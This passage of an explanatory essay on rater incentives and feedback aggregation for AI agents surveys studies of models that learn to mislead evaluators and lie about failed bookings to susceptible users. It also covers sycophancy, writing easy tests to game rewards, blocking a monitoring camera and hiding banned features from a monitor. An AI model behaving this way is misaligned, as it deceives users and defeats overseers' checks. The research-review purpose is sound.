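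Anyone who wants the panel's rating to be as close as possible to their own view therefore does best to report that view honestly. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to the economist Hervé Moulin and note that it also holds for groups who coordinate their answers.

The protection disappears when raters care which action the agent takes. Suppose three raters each assign outcome values to two actions, and the agent takes the action with the higher median value.

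| Rater | Compress the logs | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 90 |
| Second | 60 | 55 |
| Third | 50 | 40 |
| Median | 60 | 55 |

The agent compresses the logs, although the first rater would rather it asked. If that rater reports 0 for compression, the median rating for compression drops to 50 and the agent asks instead. The misreport moves the panel's rating of compression further from the first rater's real opinion, but the rater has no reason to mind. A harm limit creates the same incentive, because a rater who wants the agent to delete the backups can call compression harmful to rule it out.

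The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, explains why no cleverer voting rule removes the problem. If a rule picks one winner from three or more options, each of which can win, and voters can hold any ranking, then either some voter can sometimes gain by lying or one voter always decides the result. A majority vote between two options avoids the problem because there is no third option. The median harm rating also avoids it, because raters' preferences are assumed to be restricted: someone whose own figure is 45 must prefer a panel rating of 30 to one of 20.

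The theorem guarantees only that a rater can gain by lying in some cases. To find a lie that works, the rater needs some knowledge of how the others will answer, and a wrong guess can leave the rater worse off. The supporter of A who rates both B and C at 0 has no say in the choice between them if A turns out to have no chance.

Voters can manipulate the Borda count in a similar way. If two of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's score drops from 7 to 5, and A wins with 6. A reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, so raters can influence it in the same way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that developers who collect feedback have to design incentives as well as questions.

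### Misleading a model in training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses misreporting by people whose comparisons train a model. Each of k raters values a response by a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy or length, and the weights differ from person to person. Each rater receives a fixed list of n pairs of responses and chooses one from each pair, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their weights. A strategic rater answers as if they had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by doing this, whatever the others report.

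Existing methods fail this test even with two raters. Suppose the first rater cares only about one feature and the second only about another. Response a has 0.5 of each feature, and response b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. A method that maximises total value picks a, which has a total of 1 against 0.75 for b, and the first rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's reported total falls to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75. The method then picks b, and the first rater gets 0.75.

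A single rater can also do far more damage than this. In a five-rater version of the researchers' example, four raters care only about accuracy and the fifth cares only about flattery, each with a weight of 1. The method accepts weights of up to 4. Response a is almost perfectly accurate. Response b has no accuracy and 0.01 of flattery, but it is full of bullet points, which none of the raters care about. If everyone answers honestly, response a has a total value of about 4 and response b has 0.01.

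The fifth rater then pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 4. Under the reported weights, b is worth almost as much as a, and the example gives b just enough bullet points to score higher. The fifth rater gains 0.01 and the other four lose everything.

This attack succeeds because the honest raters use only a quarter of the range the method allows. Scaling every rater's weights to the same overall size would stop it, since one rater could no longer match four. The simpler trick with two raters would still work, with b winning by 0.53 to 0.5.

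*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about standard training on anonymous comparisons. In its model, a rater almost always gains by answering as if all their weights were larger by the same factor. A larger factor always gains them more, so no degree of exaggeration is optimal. In practice, the rater treats close calls as clear ones. For example, a rater who would honestly pick one response 60% of the time can make the gap in value look five times as large by picking it 88% of the time. Exaggerating also makes the rater's answers more consistent, so a check on stability would not expose it and might even favour it.

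### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value. Their proof turns an election into a training problem, with candidates as responses and voters as raters. Each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. If no rater can gain by misreporting in training, no voter can gain by misreporting in the corresponding election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method must then follow a single rater's preferences or choose from no more than two responses.

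Suppose the method obeys one rater out of five. That rater's favourite may be worthless to the other four, whose shared favourite is the first rater's close second choice. The method then gets a total value of about 1 when nearly 5 was available. A method limited to two responses can do even worse, because everyone may dislike both. Obeying a rater picked at random does not help either. If all five have different favourites but the same close second choice, the chosen rater's favourite is again worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth nearly 5.

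These cases involve extreme disagreement. When raters mostly want the same thing, following any one of them gives a good result, so the bound does not predict how much a real panel would lose.

To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and settle for a nearly strategyproof method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's answers most probable. The method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

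The main assumption is that the model can change each feature without affecting the others. The best behaviour then has as much as possible of each feature whose median weight is positive and as little as possible of each whose median weight is negative. This splits the decision into separate votes on whether to have more or less of each feature, and raters have no reason to lie in a vote between two options. If features conflict, for example because a model cannot be both brief and thorough, the votes affect each other and the argument no longer holds. The method also needs enough varied comparisons from each rater to show how that person would judge any behaviour the model might learn.

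If the method had everyone's exact weights, no rater could gain by lying. When the weights are estimated, the most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Quadrupling n halves this gain. The loss in average value has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. If the panel doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, which is eight times as many in total.

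The first part of this guarantee is doubtful when opinions are lopsided. The proof relies on the median of a large group being close to its average, which need not be true unless people's weights are spread evenly on both sides. The median ignores strong preferences whether they are exaggerated or sincere. In the college chatbot example, the median user loses 1 point from seeing the Pell Grant information, while the average is a gain of 9.2 points, however many users take part.

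### Paying raters or changing their weight

Another approach is to make lying expensive. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for any loss their report causes the others. Suppose the values in the example with options A, B and C are in dollars. The four people other than the exaggerating supporter value B at $280 in total and A at $190, so they lose $90 when the exaggeration switches the result from B to A. The supporter has to pay that $90 but gains only $25 from the switch. An honest supporter does not change the result and pays nothing.

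VCG offers much less protection against raters who coordinate. If two of A's supporters both report 100, 0 and 0, each pays only $15, because the other's false report makes A look more popular. Each still gains $25, so each ends up $10 better off.

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, adapt the idea to people who can compare options but cannot put a price on them. In their main application, a grid operator pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. The operator asks each household to choose between pairs of schedules, uses the answers to estimate the cost of each schedule, and calculates payments from the estimates. The paper proves that the possible gain from lying shrinks as the operator asks more questions, and tests the method in a simulated electricity market.

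The method assumes that a household's cost is a weighted sum of known features and that everyone's gains and losses can be measured in money. With ten features, the guarantee requires more than 55 comparisons per household. Household electricity suits these conditions far better than harm ratings do. To use the method for harm ratings, an operator would have to charge raters for their influence, and many people would refuse to put a price on harm to a stranger.

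Other payment schemes reward answers when nobody can check the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists output agreement, which pays raters for matching each other, and the Bayesian truth serum. Under the serum, raters give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they earn more for answers that are more common than people predicted. These schemes give raters a financial reason to be honest, but someone with a large stake in the agent's choice may be willing to give up a few cents per answer.

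Hao and Duan propose to adjust raters' influence instead of their pay. Each rater reports a probability, such as a 60% chance that a road is congested. When the platform learns the truth, it multiplies the rater's weight by

1 − α(report − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α controls how fast weights change. A rater who believes in a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.40 from reporting 100%, so honesty protects their influence.

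Some formulas for weighting raters reward exaggeration. Suppose the platform gave a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same rater would expect a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80%. Models such as Dawid–Skene judge raters by their agreement with each other, so a strategic rater can gain influence by copying the majority.

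Hao and Duan's method depends on learning the truth afterwards. Road sensors can confirm a traffic jam, but Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary online rating work has no equivalent check. An agent's operator could find out whether anyone missed the deleted backups, but could not observe what a blocked deletion would have done. The method also assumes that raters want influence for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters are more likely to care about how the trained model behaves, and such a rater might accept a lower weight later to win an important decision now.

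The guarantee is slow to take effect as well. With 50 raters, Hao and Duan's bound allows the platform's average squared error to exceed the best rater's by 0.42 after 100 rounds, even though always answering 50% would give an error of only 0.25. The allowed excess falls to 0.05 after about 7,000 rounds. Actual performance can be much better than a bound, and in their experiments the probability of picking the most accurate rater rose above 0.9.

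### Changing the panel, the opinions or the rule

Someone who wants A to win can bring that about without any rater lying. They could remove one of the two objectors from the panel, which raises A's mean to 71.25, just above B's 70. They could also persuade one objector that A is worth 66 instead of 0, or replace the mean with the median.

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) argues that research on voting focuses too narrowly on misreporting. He distinguishes manipulation of standing (who counts), measurement (what values the system records for them) and aggregation (how it combines those values). Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or group people the way gerrymandering groups voters. Outsiders can hack the system to add, remove or alter votes.

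People can also manipulate a system without redesigning it, by keeping rivals from taking part or by changing what people value. Baum's examples range from advertising to forced assimilation and killing. If AI systems had standing, someone could create supporters by copying software, and one successful attack could change the values of every copy.

Manipulation by designers can be hard to prove because several choices may be defensible. A designer can give good reasons for using either the mean or the median, but may have chosen the one that favours A. Routine data cleaning raises the same difficulty. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters, some majority verdicts on harm changed although nobody had altered an answer. An operator could make such manipulation harder by fixing the panel, the question and the rule before seeing any ratings.

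Baum counts any action as manipulation if it changes the combined values in the actor's favour, so teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote both count. He accepts that some manipulation is good, but argues that the standard for telling good from bad cannot come from society's combined values, because the standard affects what those values are. He suggests limiting what votes can decide, for example by letting an independent measure of wellbeing override them. He concedes that designers could manipulate that measure too.

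His evidence comes mostly from politics, where voter suppression and gerrymandering are well documented. Few AI systems outside research combined many people's values in 2024, so his more extreme cases, such as a country attacking another to change whose values an AI follows, are warnings about the future.

### Fake participants and corrupted answers

The proofs establish that raters can gain by lying, but they don't show whether raters do so to steer a model. The best-documented misreporting is for money. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claimed experience or personal characteristics to qualify for better-paid work. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade in worker accounts and reports that many apparent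 bots were people abroad with limited English who wanted the money.

Language models have made it easier to fake a participant. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed his checks for attention and for AI use. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about reaction times, after several of the study's 39 online participants produced results resembling simulated data. This evidence is weak because the study had few participants and did not confirm that any of them was a bot.

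In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than remaining on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. These are reasonable criticisms, though one of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected the reply.

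Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Prolific's rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate. Some who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers, so these are rates of suspicious responses. If all the suspicious responses were fake, fakes would be the majority on about a third of random five-person panels from MTurk and 0.2% of those from Prolific.

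A Prolific-funded preprint found less contamination. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from MTurk. The study used participants with high approval ratings, which may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders examine the tool. Both studies still found by far the highest rate on MTurk, so an operator's choice of platform matters a lot.

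Suspicious responses can shift an average rating. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk participants gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for in-person participants. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which did not differ significantly from the in-person average. The effect is probably strongest on this question, since people who use AI to fill in surveys have an obvious reason to approve of it.

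Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from an expert who knew all their tests. None of the tests it attempted caught it, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and participants earned $1. The researchers infer that nobody would use such an agent to make money. But someone who wants to change the result might think 100 undetected votes are well worth about $623. The main obstacle would be the platforms' checks on new accounts.

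Researchers who study corrupted feedback assume that an attacker has altered a fraction of the training data, for example by reversing some of the comparisons, and look for training methods that still work. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that this differs from strategic misreporting, because the attacker may want only to do damage and has no preferences that a better rule could satisfy.

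The damage depends on which answers the attacker reverses. Close comparisons, which honest raters find hardest, also take the fewest reversed answers to change the result. If 75% of raters prefer one response to another and random errors reverse 10% of all answers, its share falls to 70% and it still wins. But if 55% prefer it, an attacker who reverses 6% of all answers, choosing only votes for that response, cuts its share to 49% and makes it lose.

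## When the agent influences the people or models that rate it

Honest and careful raters can still give wrong ratings if the agent influences how they judge its work. Suppose an agent can repair a fault properly or apply a quick patch, and it picks whichever option raters score higher. The repair is worth 60 points, and raters give it 60. The patch is worth 40, but the agent describes it so confidently that raters give it 70. The agent applies the patch, which is worth 20 points less to the user than the repair. A limit on harm ratings has the same weakness. Suppose the agent may only take actions with a harm rating of 30 or less. If deleting the old backups deserves a rating of 40 but a reassuring description lowers it to 25, the agent is allowed to delete them.

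An agent can learn to mislead its raters without planning to, because training reinforces whatever earned a high rating, and the rating does not show how much of it was due to presentation. A strategyproof rule does not help, because it only keeps raters from gaining by misreporting, and these raters report what they believe. Taking the median does not help either if the agent's description raises everyone's rating by 30 points.

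Suppose an agent picks the top-rated of many actions, and each action's rating is its real value plus the effect of its presentation. If values and presentation effects follow independent bell curves of the same width, on average presentation accounts for half of the top-rated action's lead over a typical action. If presentation effects vary twice as widely as values, it accounts for four fifths. The agent still does better than by choosing at random, but its ratings exaggerate how much better. The problem is worst when the agent cannot improve its results, because presentation is then the only way to raise its ratings.

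### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to imitate people's judgments, then training a language model to score well with it. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could measure accuracy and persuasion separately.

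The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training hardly changed how often the model was correct, but the raters approved its outputs more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
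|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness does not explain the change. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actual correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

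Two of the three results in the table depend on a training setup with serious faults. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could not recognise a right answer.

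Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then kept the other changes but again shortened the passages for the language model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. One of the original researchers told them that the information was limited on purpose, because human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

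The critics found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that training on ratings creates an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Micah Carroll, co-led an experiment that demonstrates it. The critics' results make the original figures a poor estimate of what normal training does. But the human evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the original study still shows what can happen when a reward model judges an argument without the facts. An operator can create the same conditions by asking a rater to approve an action from its description alone.

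In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In its tests of shopping advice, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and statements that are true but leave a false impression. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which is about models telling people what they want to hear, analyses when biases in people's comparisons carry over into a trained model's behaviour.

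One remedy is to hide the agent's explanations from the rater, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent argue for an action before the rating makes undeserved approval more likely. Hiding explanations would not have helped with the programs, since the students saw only the code and it looked sound. Hiding them also removes useful information. The rater could look up that information independently, but this takes time and requires access to the same records.

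### Targeting a few susceptible users

A chatbot's users reveal a lot about themselves before they click thumbs up or thumbs down, whereas paid raters usually judge a model that knows nothing about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model might learn from such clicks in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The conversations had 128,000 different starting points and covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions and politics.

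Within a few rounds of training, the model learned harmful ways to please its users. When a booking failed, it often told the user that it had succeeded. The user could not see the error, so the false claim led to better feedback. The model also learned to support harmful plans when users wanted encouragement. Larger Gemma 2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

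In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement in conversations about personal problems. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information, even when they were not described as gullible. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Ordinary checks can easily miss such behaviour. If a model behaves badly only with the 2% of users who are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests do not include these users. On published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

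The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing in existing safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the model did better on the published tests, so it looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o mini reject harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and instead discouraged users from booking, which the AI rater was less likely to catch. Filtering training data can therefore push an agent towards harmful behaviour that the filter misses.

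When Williams and colleagues asked the trained model to reason before answering, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although they had not trained this reasoning directly. A rater who relied on the reasoning would have found a sympathetic explanation for most of the harmful responses.

No people gave feedback in these experiments, so the results are direct evidence about influence on AI raters but only indirect evidence about influence on people. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they call the feedback in the advice task unrealistic. They argue that the result matters even if only a few real users would reward such responses, which is plausible because the model needed only a few such users to learn the behavior. How often this happens in commercial training is unknown.

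Tests with real people have to separate how often a model tries to manipulate someone from how well those attempts work. A count of manipulative messages alone could overstate or understate the danger, depending on how effective the messages were. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends earlier tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measures both frequency and effectiveness in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. These experiments measure changes in people's beliefs and decisions, not in the ratings they give the model.

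### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT provided a real example in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the chatbot's model at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

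The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem because users can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company did not report an experiment with the thumbs data removed, so it is uncertain how much that data contributed.

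Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model against OpenAI's own standards for its behaviour. An operator could likewise keep a separate group of raters whose judgments never enter training. This is not a complete defence. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples can be misled too.

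OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give expert testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. It kept user feedback, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) supports this by tracing most negative feedback to unsatisfying answers. But training on users' feedback within conversations improved results on one benchmark and not on a harder one. Companies continue to use such feedback because it is cheap. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that the tools that collect it have no official standards.

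### When actions change what people want

In the patch example, the correct rating stays at 40 whatever the agent says, but there may be no single correct rating if an action changes what the rater wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

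To analyse such cases, the researchers let the value of each action depend on a person's state of mind, written θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The agent's actions can change θ. Before adding up values over time, a developer has to choose which θ judges each step. Two of the options are

- real-time value: Σ R(step t, judged by θ at step t)
- initial value: Σ R(step t, judged by θ at the start).

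In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every further one at +100. Over three exposures, the ratings he gives at the time add up to 100, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so a system maximizing this total converts him.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does | Main drawback |
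|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps | Changing Bob can be profitable |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one | Early preferences become permanent |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even with a single step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Every version of Bob | Does nothing | It may rule out helpful influence too |

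Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF is most like using Bob's final judgment, because people rate a response after it may have already persuaded them. They compare eight rules in all and conclude that each can encourage unwanted influence or make the agent too cautious to be useful.

Relying on Bob's initial judgment can go badly wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate living as one. An agent that follows his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. Bob's ratings alone are also not enough to tell which influence is acceptable. If he dislikes his first piano lessons and later loves playing, his ratings could follow the same pattern as in the conspiracy case, yet many people would be glad that someone had encouraged him.

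Shortening the period over which an agent plans removes some of these incentives. A system that considers only the next step doesn't try to change Bob, because the first exposure reduces the reward by 100. But it will still choose clickbait, which attracts users immediately and loses their trust later. Planning further ahead lets the system account for that loss, but also gives it time to benefit from changing people. For a simple model with two states of mind, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always change a person if their average real-time value is higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

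The same uncertainty affects harm ratings. If a rater lowers the harm rating for deleting the backups from 40 to 16 after weeks of reassuring reports from the agent, the operator does not know whether the rater has learned something or merely grown used to the risk. The operator could ask people who have never worked with the agent to rate the same action. If they rate it 40, the agent's reports may have influenced the original rater, and the operator can check whether those reports were true.

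### Influencing another agent's rater

An agent can also gain by influencing people who rate other agents. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes two people who want different mixes of two vaccines. Each has an AI agent that must learn that person's preferences by observing what people do. One agent can stop the other person from giving feedback, so the other agent does not know which mix to make and the first has more influence over the result. Similarly, an office agent that needs disk space could benefit from changing the opinions of the colleague whose ratings guide the backup agent.

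The essay proposes building each agent to assume that people's values are similar. The agent can then learn something about what its own person wants from anything other people do, and interfering with them would destroy that information. The agent interferes only if doing so is worth more than the information it loses.

The author concedes that this protection weakens as the agent becomes sure of its person's values, and that the assumption may be false. A commenter adds that an agent with many people to observe could learn enough from some of them and then manipulate the rest. Another objects to defining manipulation as influence that leaves its target worse off, because almost any message to a large group leaves somebody worse off and would therefore count.

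The essay also argues that if an agent could make a person do anything, and had no preference about who did what, observers could learn nothing about that person's preferences from their behaviour. This would be true even if the agent never interfered, as long as observers could not rule out interference. Real agents have less power than this, and the essay includes no experiments to support the argument. Still, the argument gives operators a reason to restrict which agents can contact a rater, because ratings are easier to trust when no agent could have interfered with the rater.

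### Rewarding an action before its results are known

Influencing a rater often takes several steps. Suppose an agent can use one step to make its rater more lenient, which loses it 10 points now but adds 20 points to each of the next three ratings. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts this as a net gain of 50 points, so the agent learns to do it. Under MONA, a Google DeepMind training method that ignores later rewards, the reward for the step is −10 plus the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The agent has no reason to learn it unless the overseer thinks a more lenient rater would be useful.

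Besides the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two other tasks. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded it for correct tests but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write very easy tests. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the measured score was lower, but the programs were better.

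The other task used a simulated grid. Pushing a box into a hole earned 1 point, and each step cost 0.01. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both into the hole and earn almost 2 points. Agents that planned far ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in only one box. Poor forecasts made the MONA agent less reliable. Letting it plan a few steps ahead helped, and the researchers could still find a setting at which it completed the task without blocking the camera.

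These tasks were small, and the two with language models had only two steps each. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone of its summaries, so the monitor's penalty probably did not cause the hiding. This does not affect the comparison with MONA.

Because MONA does not optimise total reward, it will almost always get less reward than ordinary training. In the loan task this was desirable. The applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer only 70% of the time, so the agent could get much more reward by using nationality, which it was supposed to ignore. In other tasks, the lost reward may come from good strategies whose benefits no overseer can foresee. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for then-current systems, and advised developers to improve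 monitoring first. They expected MONA to become more useful once agents could evade monitors or do serious harm before anyone noticed.

MONA would not stop the agent from choosing the patch, because the persuasion happens within the single step that the overseer rates. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot fix sycophancy either, for the same reason. They advise developers to reward steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, which may mean very small steps for a highly capable agent.

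Showing raters the results would expose some of these single-step deceptions. A user who learns that no flight exists will not reward the chatbot for claiming to have booked it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal to show raters simulated results to reduce sycophancy, but they warn that rewards based on results give the agent a reason to manipulate those results. An operator can still check afterwards whether the flight was real and use the answer to decide whether to keep the agent, without including that answer in the agent's reward.

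A better forecaster can also bring the problem back. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will work, traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it. Asking the traders to explain their forecast might reveal the trick, but they would have no reason to answer if the market paid only for accuracy.

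## Ratings at the moment of choice compared with reward modelling

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI rater judges an action just before the agent takes it. Chatbot developers more often collect ratings in advance, fit a reward model to them and use that model to train the chatbot, which then works without a rater. Both methods can use the same raters and questions, but a rating error affects one decision when the rating is made just before an action, and affects how the agent generally behaves when the rating is used for training.

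### Training an agent on comparisons

Reward modelling has three steps. First, people or AI raters read a request with two responses and pick the better one. Next, developers take a language model, make it produce a single score r for each response, and adjust it until the preferred responses tend to score higher. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, which is equivalent to minimising

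−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Here σ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the rater's actual choice. If a rater prefers compressing the logs to deleting the backups and the model scores both equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if compression is one point ahead and rises to 1.31 if compression is one point behind. Training also pushes harder on mistakes. The push is 0.73 when the preferred response is one point behind and only 0.05 when it is three points ahead.

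Finally, the agent responds to new requests, the reward model scores the responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from its starting point. The divergence is zero if the agent responds exactly as before, and grows as the agent favours responses that used to be rare. The penalty keeps the agent close to the kind of response that raters have judged.

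### How the two methods differ in practice

Reward modelling needs most of its human labour at the start. If each judgment takes a minute, people spend 167 hours on 10,000 comparisons, and the reward model can then score millions of responses. Asking three people to rate each of 10,000 actions takes 500 hours and delays every action, and each new action adds more rating time. Longer tasks take far more time to judge. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people spent roughly 800 hours labelling and checking recorded runs of agents using computers, or about 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 runs in the final set.

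AI raters are cheaper than human raters, but Sun and colleagues found that the reliable ones were too expensive for millions of judgments. They asked 27 models whether an agent had completed its task in each run. On the 284 hardest runs, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%. The most common error was accepting an agent's false claim that it had finished. The researchers then trained their own reward models, which were nearly as accurate as the reliable raters at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. These results cover only task completion, and a model that judges completion well may still miss harm.

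In unfamiliar situations, a person who rates an action when the agent proposes it can check facts that nobody had when the reward model was trained. For example, the person can open a folder called "old" and find that it contains the only copy of a database. An AI rater can read the folder too, but may fail to see why its contents matter. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) asked AI raters to classify 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best rater was right 79.9% of the time. Accuracy dropped substantially on actions from tasks where the researchers had made the computer's state riskier without changing the instruction.

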